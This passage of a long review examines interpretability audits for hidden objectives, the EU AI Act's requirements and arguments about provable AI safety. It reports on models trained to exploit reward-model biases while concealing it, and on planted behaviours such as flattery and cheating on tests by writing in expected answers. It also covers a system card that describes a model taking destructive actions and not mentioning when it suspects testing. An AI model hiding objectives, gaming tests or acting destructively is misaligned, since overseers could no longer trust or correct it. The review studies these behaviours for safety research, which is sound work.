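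Knowing where a model stores a fact may not help in choosing where to edit it, because an edit can override the fact at any point on its route to the output, regardless of where the model first retrieves it. Similarly, if a signal of 1 passes through weights of 2 and then 3, the output is 6, and doubling either weight changes it to 12.

More recent work has located whole skills instead of single facts. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) traces capabilities to particular attention heads and shows that switching those heads off can remove a chosen capability. The paper damages performance to find the heads, not to remove the capability permanently. Cloud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models quickly relearned concepts after researchers pruned the neurons responsible. They suggest that exactly the right part of a network is very hard to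 identify after training, which is a good reason to choose the part beforehand.

### An audit for a hidden objective

All these methods start from a known target. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a problem nobody had described to them. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The documents described 52 fictional biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate.

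Further training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the biases and for hiding that it was doing so. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models rather than 47 separate habits. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, they had to trace its odd behaviour to the biases and list more than 90% of them.

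| Team | Access | How it found the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Features, and replies with the opening words already written | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data | Prewritten openings, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

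The fastest solution took one researcher 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through nearly 200 of the most active features, and found one that was active on texts about reward-model biases. That feature led the researcher to the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts in the main training sample.

Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search could have replaced the internal tools in this case. Without examining the audited model's internals, they used a small, separate language model to rank the training documents by similarity to the same sentence, and one of the invented documents came 20th. Team 3 also succeeded without using the weights, so Team 4's biggest disadvantage may have been its lack of access to the training data.

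Sparse autoencoders did have some advantages over searching for similar documents. The relevant features were also active when the model put chocolate in a recipe and at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the search usually failed. Marks and colleagues conclude that internal tools can in principle add value to audits, but that more blind tests are needed to show that they do in practice. To make such tests easier, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a public model with the same kind of objective.

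### Internal tools on 56 models

Four teams and one model are too few to compare tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using four training recipes for each, which produced 56 models. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour.

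Using only ordinary conversation, the agent included the right answer in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the audited model's internals, by having a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. The effect of internal tools depended on how the audited model had been trained. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the strongest training against confessing.

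Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, though they helped with particular behaviours. In one model, the agent found the bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with conversation alone and in eight with sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders helped because the agent saw features related to regulation and asked about the subject. With three other tools, it found the bias in 14 or 15 runs.

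The investigating agent often failed even when it had the evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The model's active features included one for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have made the connection, so these results partly reflect the ability of the agent used, a small 2025 Claude model.

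### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

When people already know what they want to detect, they can use a simpler tool called a linear probe. This is a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes and sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. The sparse autoencoders did worse, which was part of the reason the team gave basic research on them a lower priority.

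Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for other tasks where sparse autoencoders might have an advantage, such as spotting misleading patterns in a dataset. The method seemed promising at first, but simple alternatives gave similar results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers add that future sparse autoencoders might still prove useful, which is a separate question from whether current ones are.

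Later evidence casts doubt on current sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well while missing most of the features that generated them.

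Still, a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. Team 1 didn't know what it was looking for, so it could not have trained a probe for reward-model biases. Document search and varied prompting are fairer comparisons for open-ended searches, and they have also done well.

### Internal evidence in system cards

By 2026, Anthropic was using evidence from inside its models in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, such as the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card's alignment chapter, features associated with rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active while the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. The assessment found no coherent misaligned goals but described the remaining risks as non-negligible.

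In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. It concludes from interpretability work that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". It also reports that the model doesn't always mention in its reasoning when it suspects it is being tested.

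The transcripts show that the model did something destructive, and the features add evidence that transcripts can't provide about whether it did so by mistake. But a feature for rule-breaking could be active simply because the action is of a forbidden kind, without affecting the model's choice. Changing the feature and checking whether the behaviour changes would be a stronger test.

Either way, we can infer little about other problems from evidence of one. This kind of monitoring usually starts from a preset list of concepts, such as deception, so it could miss problems outside the list. Even for listed concepts, features can disappear when the wording changes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of another 2026 card, argues that some of the card's verdicts are stronger than its methods justify, partly because the evaluators are largely models from the same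 family as the model being evaluated and may share its blind spots.

### How much a clean audit is worth

Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit finds nothing. If $p$ is the initial probability, $d$ is the chance that the audit detects a real problem, and $f$ is the chance of a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{problem}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

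The table uses success rates from AuditBench as detection rates and assumes no false alarms.

| Detection rate | Example | Chance of a problem after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | A search that can't find it | 10% |
| 22.2% | Average over all tools, hardest type of model | 8.0% |
| 35.5% | Conversation only, all models | 6.7% |
| 58.0% | Best tool, all models | 4.5% |
| 95% | Hypothetical | 0.6% |

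For an audit that raises no alarm to lower the chance of a problem from 10% to below 1%, it would need a detection rate of about 91%. If nobody knows the detection rate, the chance after such an audit could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. An alarm can be much more informative. With a detection rate of 35.5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, an alarm would raise the chance of a problem from 10% to 80%, and the auditors could then investigate the suspected behaviour directly.

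Even the figures in the table are probably too favourable. The AuditBench agent always made ten guesses, and a grader with the answer checked whether any of them was right. A real auditor would have to recognise the right guess without that help. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a model without one.

Repeating an audit helps only if its failures are independent from one run to the next. Suppose a tool always finds half of all possible problems and never finds the other half. One clean audit lowers the chance of a problem from 10% to 5.3%, and nine more with the same tool leave it there. Ten clean, independent audits, each with a 50% chance of detecting a problem, would lower it to about 0.01%. Results in AuditBench partly fit this pattern. Using conversation alone, the agent found a concern for animal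 welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found the bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs on one model.

A second audit with a different tool may therefore be more useful than several repeats of the first. Auditors can estimate detection rates by planting known behaviours in copies of the model. But behaviours planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than accidental ones, so the estimates may be too high for the problems that matter most.

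## What regulators and safety assessors could use

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test and document their models, and regulators can now demand access to the weights of general-purpose ones. The Act doesn't require anyone to explain or verify what happens inside a network. Modular structure could still support an argument that a model is safe, but only together with other premises that are often harder to establish.

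Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* that modular or sparse networks are more likely to support human oversight "without sacrificing performance". All three work for AryaXAI, which develops explanation methods, and they support the claim with earlier papers rather than new measurements. The performance claim is doubtful because OpenAI's sparse models need far more computation than dense models of similar ability, and some of Soligo and colleagues' navigation agents did worse at their tasks. Whether such networks help oversight depends on what overseers have to establish.

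### What the AI Act requires

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, and for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. In the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses a system.

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions for use must contain, including the system's tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect it and, where applicable, information that helps to explain outputs. For example, a bank that uses a credit-scoring system needs to know what a score means and when it is unreliable, which the provider can explain without knowing which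 neurons produce the score.

Sengupta and colleagues write that the Act calls for systems to give understandable reasons for their decisions, but Article 13 does not go that far. Article 86 comes closer, because it gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. However, that explanation concerns the system's role in the decision, not how the network works.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Article 17 requires providers to document their procedures for "design verification" as well as for testing, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The article doesn't prescribe a method, and engineers often verify a design by review or by test, so this is not a duty to prove anything about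 a network.

These three articles don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The main duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Article 53 requires all providers to document technical information. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*).

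| Provision | Applies from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13, 14 and 17, listed uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Documentation, outputs that deployers can interpret, human oversight, test procedures |
| The same articles, regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | The same |
| Article 53, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Documentation |
| Article 55, models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Testing, and measures to reduce risk |

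None of these provisions requires a proof or an account of a network's internal mechanisms.

### The Code of Practice and other countries

Providers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following a code of practice or by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) addresses model internals more directly than the Act does. Teams that evaluate a model must have adequate access to it, including "as appropriate" its activations and gradients. The Code also lists a lack of explainability among the possible sources of risk that providers should consider.

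Having access to a model's activations does not oblige anyone to interpret them. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and trials of whether a model helps people do harm, but not the analysis of circuits or features. It lists "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" only as one example of a possible safety measure. Providers may express their estimate of a risk as a word, such as "moderate", which is much weaker than a proved bound.

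The United States and Britain have mostly treated interpretability as a subject for research. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed that September, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their risk assessments when they release new models. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds research on interpretability and other subjects but places no obligation on developers.

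### Access and trade secrets

An assessor can't check a claim about a module just by sending the model inputs and reading its outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that assessors need more access than this. With the weights, assessors can design stronger attacks, study internal mechanisms and retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also want them to see information such as the training data and the developer's own test results.

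The audit experiments support the second request at least as strongly as the first. The only team that failed in Marks and colleagues' experiment had neither the weights nor the training data, and the best tool in AuditBench didn't use the audited model's internals. Access to weights matters most when outsiders have to check a developer's claim about structure.

The European Commission has had legal power to obtain such access since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risk. The Commission's *Article 92* page mentions access to source code but not weights. In July, its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified that access may include the weights and the ability "to inspect and modify the system state" while the model runs, which is needed to intervene on a suspected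 circuit. The Commission may also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't track the tests. The regulation doesn't name training data, but its list of kinds of access is open-ended.

Outside experts who work for the Commission must protect business secrets. When the Commission judges their independence, it considers their contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months, which could exclude some of the people best able to analyse a large model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines technical safeguards for remote evaluations that protect both the evaluators and the provider's data. Under the Code, providers can also let some outside evaluators work on site or on the providers' hardware.

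Secrecy makes claims about a model's structure particularly hard to check publicly. The components in Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition add up to the original weight matrices, so publishing them all would reveal the weights. A company can disclose test results without giving away its model, but not a complete decomposition. Public scrutiny would have to rely on a few confidential assessors or on partial descriptions.

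### A safety case with a module in it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write them for regulators. The Code requires something similar when a provider releases a model with systemic risk. The provider must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

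Suppose a company trains a chatbot with a removable virology module, like those in GRAM, and deletes the module from the public version. The company wants to argue that this version won't give a novice significant help in making a dangerous virus. Its argument starts from the claim that the module held the model's specialist knowledge of virology. The conclusion follows only with several other premises:

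| Premise | Possible evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The module is faithful: it held the specialist knowledge | Performance on virology falls when the module is deleted | The test texts cover only part of the subject |
| The domain covers use | Tests with realistic requests and attacks | Users paste in research papers, or retrain weights they have downloaded |
| Nothing outside the module produces the behaviour | Attempts to draw virology out of the remaining weights | The model works it out from general biology |
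| The deployed weights are those examined | Matching digital fingerprints of the two files | The company trains the model further after the tests |
| The remaining ability is too small to matter | Trials with and without the model's help | The trials involve the wrong tasks or people |

The fourth premise is the easiest to check, since comparing two files takes seconds. But it also requires the company to run its other tests on the finished chatbot, because later training might undo the separation.

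The third premise is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that something is absent. GRAM's models could still predict text on removed subjects to some extent, and their scores don't show how much of that ability came from general skill in English rather than knowledge of those subjects.

Proving one premise does little to make the others more certain. If each of the five premises has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 59%. Proving the first raises this only to 66%.

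The module still gives assessors information that tests of the chatbot can't. A model trained to refuse questions about viruses may keep the knowledge, and a new kind of prompt might get it out. If the knowledge is gone, assessors have a reason to expect good test results to hold for prompts nobody has tried.

### Checking again after an update

A safety case applies to one version of a model. Under the Code, a provider must update its report when there are reasonable grounds to think that its justification no longer holds, for instance because further training has materially changed what the model can do. If the change was deliberate, the provider must complete a new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. Under the Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system is an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Another company that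 makes such a change takes on the provider's duties if the system is still high-risk.

Modules could reduce the work of re-checking a network after retraining. If a company retrains one module and changes no other weights, proofs about the other modules remain valid as long as the retrained module still meets its contract. If its outputs can now fall outside the range in the contract, any property that relied on that range would need a new proof, even for modules whose weights haven't changed.

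Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, and then none of the old proofs automatically applies to the new version. To benefit from modules, developers would have to freeze the rest of the network while training a module, as Somani did when training program heads, and accept any loss in performance.

The Code already lets a provider skip some steps, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. This doesn't depend on modules. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher, and there must be no known differences that would materially increase the risk. Showing that most modules are unchanged could help meet the second condition, but a changed module might still be dangerous.

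### When a structural score becomes a target

A regulator might be tempted to set a minimum clusterability score, because anyone with the weights can calculate one cheaply. But a developer could raise the score without changing the model's behaviour at all. Suppose input $a$ belongs to one cluster and input $b$ to another. Each feeds a ReLU neuron in its own cluster, and the output belongs to $b$'s cluster:

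$$y=\text{ReLU}(a)+\text{ReLU}(b).$$

In the last layer, one link of weight 1 stays within a cluster and another crosses between clusters. Golechha and colleagues' measure, the share of squared weight that stays within clusters, is therefore 0.5. The developer then multiplies the weight into the first neuron by 10 and the weight out of it by 0.1:

$$y=0.1\,\text{ReLU}(10a)+\text{ReLU}(b).$$

The output is the same for every input, but the score for the last layer is now 1/1.01, or 0.99. The first layer scores 1 both before and after, since none of its links cross.

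The regulator could require a standard scale for each neuron's weights. The developer could then add neurons that have strong links within their cluster but no effect on the output, and the regulator would need another rule to exclude them. Even an honest developer could meet the target without gaining much. For example, Golechha and colleagues' clustered language models scored well, but their clusters didn't specialise more by task.

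Explanation tools have the same weakness. Sengupta and colleagues describe an experiment with SHAP, a widely used method that estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. Researchers built a model that based its decisions on a sensitive attribute, such as race, while SHAP attributed them to a harmless one.

The Code offers some protection against this. For the risks it names, including biological weapons and loss of control, providers must define measurable risk levels in terms of what a model can do. They can add other metrics, but a structural score can't replace the capability criteria.

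A test is harder to game if the assessor chooses it after the developer has committed to an explanation. The developer could submit a description of a circuit, and the assessor could then pick inputs and interventions and check whether the description correctly predicts what the full model does. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit would do well on one such test, because it correctly predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones.

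### What the evidence allows now

The instructions required by Article 13 must describe known circumstances that could reduce accuracy. A circuit can predict an error in circumstances that ordinary testing missed. Anyone can then confirm the error by running the full model, so the circuit doesn't have to be completely faithful.

Auditors can use features as leads to follow up with other tests. Developers can offer removable modules as one safeguard among several, provided they test what the model can still do once the modules are removed. For small controllers with a few numerical inputs, a solver can already prove that a property holds over the whole input space. Such a proof doesn't require the network to have modules, and a product regulator could accept it as evidence for that property.

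Other uses would need a faithful decomposition of the deployed model, with limits on everything the description leaves out. These uses include certifying from structure alone that a model has no hidden objective, approving an update after checking only the module that changed, and approving a module once for reuse in other models, as engineers do with standard parts. Reuse would also require a contract that holds in each new network, because the network's other parts may send the module inputs that the first network never produced.

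## Arguments about whether structure can replace a guarantee

Some researchers argue that only proof can make powerful AI systems safe. Most of their proposals involve verifying a simpler program that checks a neural network's actions or replaces the network, so they don't require a proof about the network itself. Critics doubt that anyone can describe the world, or what people want from it, exactly enough for such proofs to matter. AI systems have since made proofs much easier to find, but people still have to choose what to prove.

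### The case for proof

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro take the strictest position. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful AI systems should run only if they come with a proof that they meet requirements written by people. Their main argument has four steps:

1. A computer has a finite number of states.
2. By a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, any statement that holds in every possible case has a proof.
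3. So if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.
4. A sufficiently capable AI system may well find that way.

The third step is right in principle, since a list of every state would itself be a proof. But the list may be far too long to write or check. Even a small language model has too many possible ten-token prompts to check one by one, so a proof can exist without ever being found.

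The fourth step doesn't always hold. A lock with a 128-bit key opens for one of about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible keys, so nobody can prove that a guess will never open it. But a thief who tried a trillion keys a second would need about five billion billion years on average. The lock is secure even though a violation exists, because the violation is so hard to find.

Neural networks currently have no such protection. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. The argument gives a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it doesn't show that a useful proof is within reach.

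### Proofs about something other than the network

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, divide a safety guarantee into three parts. The table applies them to an imaginary delivery robot.

| Part | Purpose | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system's actions affect the world | People move at most 3 metres a second. The robot moves at most 1 metre a second, detects everyone within 2.5 metres and can stop in half a second |
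| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The robot never touches anyone while it is moving |
| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right | A person and the robot can close a gap of at most 2 metres while it brakes, so braking at 2.5 metres is enough |

A short program, called a gatekeeper, can enforce the rule by braking whenever someone comes within 2.5 metres, whatever route a neural network has chosen. The proof covers only the gatekeeper and the brakes, so the network can be any size and needs no modules.

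For more complicated actions, the AI system would have to submit a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper would check the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for general mathematics that is only 300 lines long. The gatekeeper doesn't have to trust the system that produced the proof, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

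They also propose replacing the network with ordinary code. They expect that powerful verified systems will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look "far too messy" to verify easily. In their view, networks are valuable because they learn well, but code could run what a network has learned just as efficiently. An AI system could write this code directly, or interpretability tools could extract it from a trained network.

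Structure inside the network would matter most for extracting a program from it. The program wouldn't have to be faithful to the network if developers deployed it instead of the network and proved what they need about the program itself. A mistake in the extraction may then make the program perform worse, but it can't invalidate the proof.

However, this works only if the network's knowledge fits into a program that is easier to verify than the network. A program containing millions of unexplained numbers would be little easier to verify. The parameter components that Bushnaq and colleagues extracted from a small language model may contain as many numbers as the weights they replace. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) also doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

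A gatekeeper avoids this difficulty when the rules of a domain are simpler than good behaviour within it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays well. A gatekeeper programmed with the rules can block every illegal move without explaining why the network produced it, but most real-world domains have no explicit set of rules to check against.

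### Modelling the physical world

Nora Ammann, another of the framework's authors, answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and attributes the two most substantive critiques to Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro replies that known physical laws cover everyday phenomena, and that engineers can design systems so that simple models apply to them. For instance, chip designers follow rules that make a chip's behaviour predictable.

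This reply works well for brakes and chips, but less well for living things. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They suggest including uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that is provably safe for $n$ steps according to the model is actually safe with probability at least

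$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

For $\epsilon=0.001$, this is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. Developers could limit how long a system runs before they verify it again. But someone has to estimate $\epsilon$ from evidence, and the guarantee is no more reliable than that estimate.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof needs a model that covers every action the gatekeeper might allow. The system's own knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can read or check.

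Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, thinks the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality and that the verification is sound. He would rather its advocates spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, because anyone can dispute the figure of 3 metres a second. But someone running at 6 metres a second could still collide with the moving robot without invalidating the proof.

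How practical a guarantee is depends on what has to be proved, as DNA synthesis shows. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI systems for biochemical design would not synthesise anything unless it was provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds objected that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro has since explained that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesis machine would provably make nothing else. This is much more practical, and it would stop a rogue AI system from ordering a virus that isn't on the list. But the proof shows only that the machine follows the list, so the board still has to decide without a proof which sequences are safe.

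People's reactions are harder still to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest assuming that people might do anything within a stated set, as the robot's world model does by limiting only their speed. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could do this for human psychology. Reactions to a sentence have no known limit comparable to a top speed. If the model allows every possible reaction, no sentence can be proved harmless. This kind of guarantee therefore suits machines with a few well-understood physical effects much better than it suits chatbots.

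A British programme based on these ideas has moved towards narrower uses. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had planned to fund a general-purpose workflow for producing AI systems with guarantees, but its *Safeguarded AI* page reports that ARIA cancelled this part in a "strategic pivot". ARIA expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Both fields have unusually exact specifications, though the change doesn't show that the general workflow was impossible.

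### Can complex systems have simple mechanisms?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that researchers can reduce large networks to mechanisms at all. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking every molecule. They argue that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out almost everything, including rare cases that no simple rule covers and that are often dangerous.

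They also point to a poor record. In one example, researchers spent months finding a group of components responsible for a task in a 70-billion-parameter model, but the components worked less well when the question's format changed slightly.

The point about rare cases is strong, and the evidence from proofs supports it, since small leftover errors in proofs ruin the bounds. But a short explanation is sometimes enough to predict a rare failure, as with Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit.

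The argument about length relies on the assumptions that one explanation has to cover the whole model and that a person has to understand it. An explanation of a single behaviour can be much shorter, and the Alignment Research Center hopes to use explanations that only a program needs to read. A complex system can also have useful parts. In Herbert Simon's example of an insulated building, one thermometer per room can be enough to track the temperature, even though the building contains countless molecules.

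Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering, which identifies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. They report that it has made models more honest and harder to attack. These results are useful, but they don't provide a guarantee either, because a description of a network's typical activity can be accurate on average without setting a limit on what the network will do in a particular case.

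### Interpretability as a medical scan

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a case for interpretability that doesn't depend on proof. He argues that behaviour is an unreliable guide to deception because a deceptive model would try to behave well. He compares asking such a model about its aims to asking people whether they are terrorists. He hopes for something like an MRI scan for models, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. In 2025 he bet strongly that this would exist within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

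The premise about behaviour is sound, but it doesn't show that internal evidence is reliable. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one of its models and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. On those figures, the features covered about 3% of the concepts. In AuditBench, the best tool for finding planted behaviours didn't use the model's internals.

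A scan that met the goal would still leave some risk, as audits do. If a system has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and a scan that detects 90% of hidden objectives finds nothing, the chance is still about 1%, which is high for a system that could cause a catastrophe. Theoretical results also show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can hide behaviour in a network so that no efficient inspection will find it.

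Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. He thinks interpretability will not reliably detect deception but should be one of several safety methods used together. Hatfield-Dodds also favours using several methods, as do Dalrymple and colleagues, so the two sides disagree more about what each method can establish than about what to fund.

A portfolio is most useful if its methods fail for different reasons. A model that recognises when someone is testing it might pass several behavioural tests at once. A gatekeeper could still limit the damage, because the robot's brakes work the same way whether or not the network is deceptive. Conversely, a scan might reveal a problem that the gatekeeper's specification doesn't cover.

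### Proved properties and human values

Suppose someone proves that a module in a medical chatbot correctly calculates the lethal dose of a drug for every body weight. The answer could help a nurse prevent an overdose or a poisoner cause one. The difference lies in the person asking, not in the network's weights, so a true statement about a module may not establish whether its answers will lead to harm.

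Writing a requirement about harm is difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the user's life, so the rule requires a very detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

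A simpler substitute may work in ordinary situations and fail when a capable system pursues it. The delivery robot could obey its rule by stopping in a doorway during a fire. A more capable system is more likely to find cases where following the rule does not serve its purpose.

Learning people's values from their choices doesn't solve the problem either, because many different values can explain the same choices. If someone chooses tea over coffee, tea might be worth 1.5 to them and coffee 1, or tea might be worth 10 and coffee 1. They would give up a certain cup of coffee for an even chance of tea or nothing only in the second case. A proof that a system respects the learned values would apply only to whichever set of values the program selected.

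Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety have to state in some form what a system should aim for. They also note that requirements can be easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision, but nobody can define exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. This helps with physical safety, but it means a network's modules may have no natural safety requirements of their own.

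Tegmark and Omohundro suggest the highest-level rules might one day encode basic human values. They don't explain how to write such rules, and they recommend starting with easier requirements, such as making it impossible to log in to a computer without valid credentials. Secure computers would be valuable even if nobody ever formalised human values, but they wouldn't make an AI system's aims good.

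### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would make proofs much easier to produce, and it has. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge produced it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

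The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, without anyone having to read the 17 million lines. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent checkers had accepted the proof, one of them in less than 28 minutes.

People did have to read the statement of the theorem, because a checker can't tell whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. The communities' first criterion was therefore that experts had vetted it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts how an early version omitted the condition excluding the point 1. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and that function has no value at 1. Lean requires a value everywhere, and the library's construction happened to give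 about −0.977. If it had given 0, the formal statement would have been false even if the real hypothesis is true.

Other statements have gone wrong in similar ways. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows all the numbers to be zero. In about 38 of the 290 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed the checker could easily have assumed so.

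Some statements are also too long to check easily. The formal classification of finite simple groups, a large theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that these definitions are right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

A failed proof often exposes a mistake in a theorem, but a mistake in a safety requirement can go unnoticed because it makes the requirement too easy to meet. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 provably meets this specification, even though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

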